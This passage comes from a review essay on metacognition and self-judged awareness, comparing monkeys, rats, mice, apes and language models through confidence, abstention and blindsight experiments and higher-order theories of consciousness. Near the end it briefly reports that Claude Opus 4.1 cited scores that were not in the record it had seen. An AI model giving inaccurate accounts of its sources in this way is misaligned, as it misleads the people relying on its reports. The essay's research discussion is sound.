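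More accurate models tended to show less of this gap, but the gap is hard to measure in a model that seldom errs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had its largest gap, 93 points, on an 88-question task where its accuracy implies only two wrong answers. Without that task, its average gap would be about 26 points, which is still substantial, but each model took the test only once.

In the sixth task, a model could answer directly, ask for a hint first, or decline to answer. A right answer earned full credit without a hint and half credit with one, and declining earned a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered 98.6% of the questions directly, and Cacioli describes them as monitoring their answers but not using that monitoring to regulate their behavior before they answer.

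The payoffs make that conclusion doubtful. Even if a hint guaranteed the right answer, asking for one would raise the model's expected score only when its chance of being right without the hint was below one half. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 91% of the available credit, and perfect use of hints would have added about 4.5 points. The model therefore had little to gain by asking, just as Foote and Crystal's rats had little to gain by declining a test.

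### Asking a teammate what is in the bag

A second study by Ackerman is closer than the Delegate Game to the tests in which apes look for missing information. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models and 10 people on short stories. In one, the player puts a stapler in a bag and leaves the room while other characters stay behind. The player will then have to name what is in the bag. The player loses half a point for asking a teammate who knows and earns one point for a right answer.

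Models that had to act at once, without written reasoning, did no better than chance at choosing to ask when their own information might be out of date. The newest did as well as people at telling whether a *teammate's* information was out of date. Ackerman ran two more versions with some of the more successful models, whose average scores were as follows.

| Version | Player's own knowledge | Teammate's knowledge |
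|---|---|---|
| Standard stories | 53% | 89% |
| A list of what each character knows replaces the story | 92% | 98% |
| The model answers a question instead of acting | 62% | 95% |

The payoffs might explain part of the failure, because a model that thought the stapler was probably still in the bag would earn more on average by not asking. But the model did much better with the same payoffs when it saw the list. The models also did badly when they only had to answer a question about what they knew.

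Some recent models matched people when they could reason in writing first, so this failure holds only for models that must act immediately. A model can pass without looking inward, though, because any reader can work out from the story that the player's information may be out of date, just as Anna can work out whether Ben knows about the meeting. The game tests whether a model applies to itself a rule it already applies to others, which children also seem to find hard until they are about six.

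### What stated confidence follows

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) adapted the experiments in which rats choose and then decide how long to wait for water. A model answered a question and stated its confidence. In a later step that it had not been told about, it decided whether to give its answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The study tested eight models, including Gemma 4 31B and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

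All the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but their stated confidence predicted abstaining better than it predicted correctness. In the models that did not write out their reasoning, the probabilities assigned to the answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. These probabilities predicted abstaining and correctness about equally well.

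Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that the probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model abstained, but it predicted correctness no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects a readiness to stand by the answer.

In Gemma 4, activations recorded just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted the later choice well. Adding activity along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained. Stated confidence in these models is therefore tied to a state that helps determine what the model does next, and is not just a phrase that suits the question. That state could still be a poor estimate of accuracy. A student who is wrongly sure of an answer will both say she is sure and refuse to cross it out, so her confidence would also predict her choice beyond what her accuracy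 explains.

Newer models can also be badly wrong when they state high confidence. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answered multiple-choice legal questions. When the correct option was missing, it still picked an option 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Discarding answers with a confidence below 0.90 removed many of the wrong picks, but someone had to find that cut-off using questions with known answers.

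In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), researchers trained models to predict their own accuracy. Some of what the models learned was how well they did on familiar subjects, and this did not carry over to new ones. They also learned to track how consistent their answers would be, which depends on how much of the probability falls on one option. This tracking was less precise, but it did carry over to new subjects.

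Researchers have long used transfer to new problems to distinguish monitoring from habit in animals, and here a signal from the model's own processing did transfer. The signal is limited because a model may repeat a falsehood learned from its training text as consistently as a truth. It can also still be read as first-order, since a model might use the concentration of probabilities to predict its accuracy without representing those probabilities as its own.

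## What judging oneself aware requires, and which creatures have it

A woman who says "I can see a red light" describes the light and also attributes a mental state to herself. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers asks what produces such judgements. He distinguishes plain reports of experience, such as "I am feeling pain now", from "problem reports", such as "I can't see how consciousness could be physical". His meta-problem is to explain why people make problem reports. He thinks science can solve it in principle, because a report is behaviour, and some mechanism must produce it whether or not it is true.

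Plain reports need the same kind of explanation, and researchers can look for the mechanism without first deciding whether a creature is conscious. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* (Paul, Sher and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a conscious emotion, which may be only a raw feeling, from a subjective emotion, which, strictly defined, includes awareness that one is the subject of it. An animal might therefore feel pain without ever judging that it does, so evidence that it can't make the judgement would not be evidence that it feels nothing.

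### Four theories of the judgement

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks the judgement comes from a model that the brain uses to control attention. *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) describes attention as a competition among signals for the brain's limited computing resources. It proposes that the brain controls this competition better with a simplified model of it, much as it moves an arm better with a rough model of the arm. When a man attends to an apple, the model leaves out the competing signals and represents him as having an experience of the apple, so he concludes that he has one. In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano calls this a higher-order theory because the model represents one of the brain's own processes, but he does not think the model is an explicit thought.

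In Graziano's theory, confidence monitoring is neither necessary nor sufficient for judging oneself aware. A person can be aware of a road sign that is too blurred to read. A macaque that bets low on a blurred picture needs a signal about how good its evidence is, but that signal is not a model of what it is attending to. According to the review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, Graziano and Sabine Kastner have also argued that the same machinery works out what other people are aware of and what we are aware of ourselves. If so, tests of whether animals follow each other's attention may bear more directly on whether they judge themselves aware than decline tests do.

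The philosopher David Rosenthal holds that a mental state is conscious when one has a suitable thought that one is in it. On this view, a woman consciously sees red if she is in a visual state and also has a thought that she is seeing red, though she usually does not notice the thought. This thought is part of what makes her seeing conscious, and having it requires at least a minimal concept of seeing.

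Rosenthal also thinks that confidence is neither required nor sufficient. In *Consciousness and confidence* (2019), he argues that consciousness is tied to subjective report, not confidence, and that in unusual cases people can be confident even when their perception is wholly unconscious. For example, a patient who cannot see a light but has learned that his guesses about it are usually right could be confident in his next guess.

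Neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's theory comes closest to confidence monitoring. Activity in the visual parts of the brain can come from an object, from imagination or from noise. Lau proposes that a higher-order process distinguishes these sources, and a person consciously perceives something when the process classes the activity as reflecting the world. According to Closer To Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory*, the process itself is not conscious.

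Lau's theory requires some monitoring of how far a signal can be trusted. The ability to judge one's own answers is neither necessary nor sufficient. A man imagining an apple can be sure that it is red while knowing that there is no apple. Similarly, the dolphin Natua may have doubted whether a tone was high or low without doubting that there was a tone. *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025) discusses evidence that people tell whether they are seeing or imagining something from signals in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area, which higher brain regions monitor. Such monitoring could produce just the judgment "there is an apple", so a creature would need something more to judge that it is *aware* of an apple.

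Carruthers holds that people learn about their own minds largely by applying to themselves the ability they use to interpret others. On this view, judging oneself aware requires concepts such as seeing and knowing, along with evidence about what one is looking at and doing. A feeling of confidence may also be evidence, but it is neither required nor sufficient.

Proust describes a 2014 study she did with Stéphane Bernard and Fabrice Clément that fits this separation. Three-year-olds chose sensibly which trials of a visual test to accept or skip, but how well they chose was not correlated with their scores on tests of understanding that someone can have a false belief. As with the autism study, noisy scores could hide a real correlation, but the result suggests that a child can use her uncertainty before she is good at thinking about minds.

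Theorists also disagree about how rich a self-attribution has to be. Paul and colleagues report that Carruthers, defending his own higher-order theory of consciousness, concluded that most animals probably lack conscious experience. Other higher-order theorists think much simpler representations of one's own states would be enough.

None of the four theories treats confidence monitoring as sufficient, and only Lau's requires anything like it. Monitoring still matters because a judgement of awareness could be right only by luck if it did not depend on the creature's own states, and monitoring is the form of that dependence that experimenters can test without words.

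### Five requirements

We can order the requirements for judging oneself aware by how much a creature must represent about itself, using a monkey that glimpses a faint light as an example.

1. **A signal of reliability.** Something in the monkey varies with how good its evidence about the light is.
2. **Use in control.** The monkey uses that signal to decline a test, place a bet, wait or look again.
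3. **Independence from public cues.** It still does so when the look of the light, the delay and its own hesitation give it nothing to go on.
4. **Representation as its own state.** It registers that it is seeing badly, and not only that the light is faint.
5. **Representation as awareness.** It registers that it sees, or does not see, the light.

Experimenters need to rule out public cues mainly to show that a creature is judging its own state, since the judgment itself can rely on such cues. The man who concluded from his own slowness that he had forgotten a colleague's name relied on a public cue, yet he represented the forgetting as his own, and he could tell us so. An animal cannot tell us, so an experimenter who has not excluded public cues cannot know whether it reached any such conclusion.

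A monkey's confidence signals alone cannot separate "the light is faint" from "I am seeing badly", because both are reasons to decline the trial. An experiment would need to give the monkey a reason to tell them apart. It could dim the light on some trials and briefly disturb the monkey's visual cortex with a magnetic pulse on others. One key would brighten the light, and another would repeat it after the pulse had worn off. Choosing the right key could still be a learned response to two different impressions. The evidence would be stronger if the monkey also chose correctly in a new task, with sounds and a pulse to the auditory cortex.

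### Monkeys that find a light and class it as absent

The experiments closest to the last requirement began with a monkey named Helen. In the 1960s, Larry Weiskrantz removed her primary visual cortex, the main entry point for visual signals to the cortex, and she seemed completely blind. Nicholas Humphrey, then his student, recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* that he sat with her and offered her treats for any attempt to use her eyes. She soon took pieces of apple from his hand, and within a week she would touch a little light when it flashed. After seven years of this, she could run around an arena without hitting obstacles and find peanuts on the floor.

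Helen's behaviour did not reveal whether she was aware of seeing anything, but Weiskrantz could ask human patients. *A little history goes a long way* describes how he had them guess about a light in the blind part of their visual field, then press a "commentary key" to indicate whether they had seen it. Many guessed well but reported seeing nothing, a condition known as blindsight.

In 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig looked for a way to give monkeys a commentary key. Their macaques had lost the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain, which affects the opposite half of the visual field. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes the two tasks they used.

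In the first task, a monkey touched a square in the middle of a screen, a light flashed in one of the four corners, and the monkey earned a reward by touching that corner. The monkeys were right more than 90% of the time even when the light was on their blind side. In the second task, some trials had no light, and the right response on those trials was to touch a large white square on the monkey's good side. When a light flashed on the blind side, the monkeys touched the white square, as if there had been no light. *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight* (1997) reports that in a follow-up, all three monkeys touched the white square even when the lights were bright enough for them to locate.

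The philosophers Christopher Mole and Sean Kelly objected in 2006 that the monkeys may have consciously seen the lights in the first task and failed to notice them in the second. The second task has a more complicated rule, which takes up more working memory, and its white square is on the good side, so both could have drawn the monkeys' attention away from the blind side. Allen-Hermanson accepts that the original experiments do not rule this out, but doubts that damage to the primary visual cortex would impair working memory.

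Allen-Hermanson also finds it odd that the monkeys, if they had blindsight, did not touch the lights on the blind side in the second task, since they could locate them and would still have earned a reward. People with blindsight also rarely use their residual vision unprompted, and researchers often have to coax them into guessing.

In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) answered part of the objection by using identical lights in both tasks within one session. Two Japanese macaques responded with their eyes. In the forced task, a light always appeared in one of two places, and the monkey had to look at it. In the detection task, a light appeared on 30% of trials, and the monkey had to keep its eyes still on the rest.

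If a monkey identifies the light on a proportion *k* of forced trials and guesses on the rest, it will be right on a proportion *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of all forced trials. A score of 94% then implies that it identified the light on about 88% of trials, so it should find about 88% of lights in the detection task.

| Monkey and light | Right when forced | Expected detection | Actual detection |
|---|---|---|---|
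| T, blind side | 94% | 88% | 51% |
| A, blind side | 92% | 85% | 58% |
| T, faint light on good side | 83% | 67% | 70% |
| A, faint light on good side | 91% | 82% | 84% |

The monkeys missed far more lights than expected on the blind side, but not when the lights were faint and on the good side. Yoshida and Isa also varied how often a light appeared, which changed how readily the monkeys responded. This let the researchers separate willingness to respond from the ability to tell a light from nothing. In the detection task, that ability was above zero on the blind side but clearly lower than in the forced task.

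This is good evidence that the gap is not just an effect of weak signals or caution. However, the gap may not be unique to brain damage. Hampton, in *Animal consciousness*, points out that healthy monkeys and people also locate things they fail to detect, given a suitable display.

A first-order explanation, which involves no self-monitoring, is also possible. Signals from the blind side might rise and fall together. A monkey choosing between two places could still pick the stronger signal, because the shared fluctuation would affect both equally. But if it judged whether there was a light by how strong the signals were, the fluctuation would often mislead it. It would then locate lights that it failed to detect.

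The monkey's response is also ambiguous, as Natua's third paddle was. Touching the white square could mean "I did not see a light" or "there was no light", and only the first is about the monkey's own state. Yoshida and Isa say that the response is an introspective report for a person, but an economic decision about how to get juice for a monkey. They think direct proof would require the monkeys to judge their confidence as well.

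*Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys* gives some indirect evidence about confidence. Monkeys searched a screen with their eyes for a hidden area, and a visual cue signalled that they had found it. They stopped searching when the cue appeared on their good side but kept going when it appeared on their blind side, though they still learned from it. They seem to have been less sure that they had found the area when the cue was on the blind side. But a weaker visual signal might also be less able to stop a search, without any judgement of confidence.

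Mice can also show the blindsight pattern. Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026), in *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, trained mice to run towards a target on the left or right of a virtual scene, or to a central target if there was nothing on either side. After losing the left primary visual cortex, mice mostly ran to the centre even when there was a target on the right. When the researchers removed the central target, the mice ran to the right more often with a target there than in an empty scene. Of 16 mice, 14 met the criterion for blindness on the right, and 8 of those showed blindsight-like behaviour.

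Bhatla and colleagues reject the interpretation of the central target as an uncertainty response. Running to the centre when there was a target on the right earned nothing and brought a longer delay, and the mice did better when they could not do it. A central target that the mouse sees well might instead compete with a weak signal from the right. When the researchers dimmed the right-hand target for intact mice, they also ran to the centre, but they did not find the dim target when it appeared alone, so a weak signal alone does not reproduce the pattern. The experiment is better evidence of two kinds of visual processing than of a mouse judging that it sees nothing.

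### Cues that are too brief to see

Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, tried to separate aware from unaware perception without relying on subjects with brain damage or on a commentary key. In the human version of their task, a star flashed beside one of two treasure chests, and the reward was always in the other. People who saw the star soon learned to choose the opposite side. When the star was too brief for them to notice, they did worse than chance because it drew them towards the wrong chest.

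The rhesus monkeys did the same. They learned the rule when the cue was long, but with brief cues they were right only 43.5% of the time and did not improve over hundreds of trials. They would have been right about half the time if the brief cues had not affected them. Crump and Birch describe a related task in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals*, which measured how quickly subjects found a target. When the cue lasted 250 milliseconds, four macaques and the human subjects found the target faster after an informative cue than after an uninformative one. When the informative cue lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds, they found it more slowly.

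A long cue is also a stronger signal, so subjects may learn from it more easily whether or not they are aware of it. To check this, Ben-Haim's team told some of the people about the brief cues partway through. Many of them then reported seeing the cues and did nearly as well as with long ones, although the cues were no stronger. Researchers can't tell monkeys about the cues. Crump and Birch think it is reasonable to extend the conclusion to macaques because they are so similar to people, but say the argument would not work for bees or octopuses.

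Hampton adds that the result is not a true double dissociation, which requires two manipulations with opposite effects on two kinds of behaviour. Ben-Haim's team changed only the length of the cue, in one kind of task. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, calls the argument circular because it relies on people's reports to establish that the pattern indicates awareness, then assumes the pattern means the same in monkeys. He thinks the monkeys' pattern may show only that a cue must be conspicuous before an animal can learn to override its reflex to look at it.

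Crump and Birch suggest gradually varying the length of the cue to find where performance suddenly improves. If performance suddenly improved at the same length in many different tasks, including tests of metacognition, signal strength would be a less likely explanation.

The experiment also doesn't test self-attribution, because the monkeys had no way to report whether they had seen the cue. The results would look the same if they perceived some cues consciously but never judged that they did. Cowey and Stoerig's white square comes closer to meeting the last requirement, though the design was weaker. A combined test could let monkeys bet on whether there had been a cue and check whether their bets changed at the same cue length as their performance.

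Gutfreund raises a similar problem about crows. In a 2020 study by Andreas Nieder and colleagues, crows reported whether a faint stimulus had appeared. A coloured signal after a delay showed which response meant "yes", so the crows could not plan a movement beforehand. The activity of some neurons varied with the crow's answer even when the stimulus was the same, and the team called this a neural correlate of sensory consciousness. Gutfreund replies that every perceptual decision must involve some neural activity that differs with the answer. The crow may also have been reporting on the stimulus rather than on its own seeing.

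### Where the evidence places each creature

The table lists the furthest requirement that the evidence supports for each creature.

| Creature | Furthest requirement with support | Strength of evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult humans | Representation as awareness | Strong | People often misjudge their own states |
| Macaques with damaged visual cortex | Representation as awareness | Very weak | They may be reporting that there was no light |
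| Healthy macaques | Independence from public cues | Fairly strong | They may be judging only the chance of food |
| Rats | Independence from public cues | Moderate | They may be judging only the chance of water |
| Language models | Independence from public cues | Weak, and varies by model | The whole question is public |
| Great apes | Use in control | Fairly strong | Response competition explains much of their looking |
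| Jays and crows | Use in control | Moderate | They could use the number of shuffles or the length of the wait |
| Honeybees | Use in control | Moderate | They may land only when the evidence is good |
| Capuchins | Use in control | Weak to moderate | They often look when they have no need to |
| Pigeons | Use in control | Weak and mixed | They often fail when they must decide before the test |
| Dogs | Use in control | Weak | Response competition |
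| Mice | Use in control | Weak | They ask for hints they do not need |
| Dolphin | Use in control | Weak | There was one animal, and declining led to food |

These grades depend heavily on which tests researchers have run. Rats rank above apes because of the waiting experiments, in which rats waited longer after right choices than after wrong ones about the same mixture of smells. Apes have mostly been tested on the tubes task, where public cues and response competition are hard to rule out. The ranking therefore doesn't show that rats know more about themselves than chimpanzees do.

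A large gap separates macaques that respond to private cues from anything that represents a state as its own. Silencing parts of the frontal cortex impaired macaques' bets but not their answers, so their confidence depends on a process beyond the one that produces the answers. Paul and colleagues report that defenders of higher-order theories cite evidence from people's dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, also in the frontal cortex, which is more active when they are aware of a stimulus than when they are equally accurate but unaware. The link between this activity and awareness is disputed, and the region is also important for working memory. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that macaques' confidence is a simpler form of what people use to judge themselves aware.

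### When the words and the monitoring come apart

A language model can write "I am aware of the question" as easily as it can write that it is unsure, so the table leaves out what models write about themselves. In 1987 Chalmers argued that almost any intelligent machine would say that it is conscious and be puzzled about it. This prediction is hard to test on language models, because their training text is full of people saying that they are conscious and puzzled about it.

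A model can also monitor its confidence without putting it into words. Gemma 3 12B's unstated confidence, for example, predicted its changes of mind. Young children's words can also fail to match their monitoring. A developer could train a model to deny being aware, and the denial would be no better evidence than a claim to be aware.

Teaching may connect acting on uncertainty with reporting it. According to Proust, a 2013 study by Kristen Lyons and Simona Ghetti found that children aged three to five skipped trials in much the same pattern as they reported doubt, but the researchers had first taught them which words to use for their feelings of uncertainty. A child who learns to say "I'm not sure" already has a feeling to attach the words to, whereas a language model learns the words first, so its developers would have to show that later training tied them to something the model monitors.

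Chalmers proposes a "coherence test" for theories of consciousness, in which the explanation of why people report consciousness should fit with the explanation of consciousness itself. The equivalent test for self-monitoring is whether the state a report describes helps to cause the report. An experimenter could keep the prompt fixed, change the relevant state inside the model and see whether its report changed to match. Lindsey's experiments, which inject concepts into a model, come close to such a test, but the models that Singh and colleagues tested could not tell an injection from a manipulated prompt.

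Lau's theory suggests another test. If judging oneself aware depends on distinguishing perception from imagination, the nearest equivalent in a language model may be distinguishing what its prompt contained from what it made up. Claude Opus 4.1 did badly at this when it cited scores that were not in the record it had seen. After a long task, an experimenter could ask a model which facts it had read and which it had supplied, and include invented facts as plausible as the real ones. Success would show that the model tracks where its information came from, but it could do that without representing itself as aware of anything.
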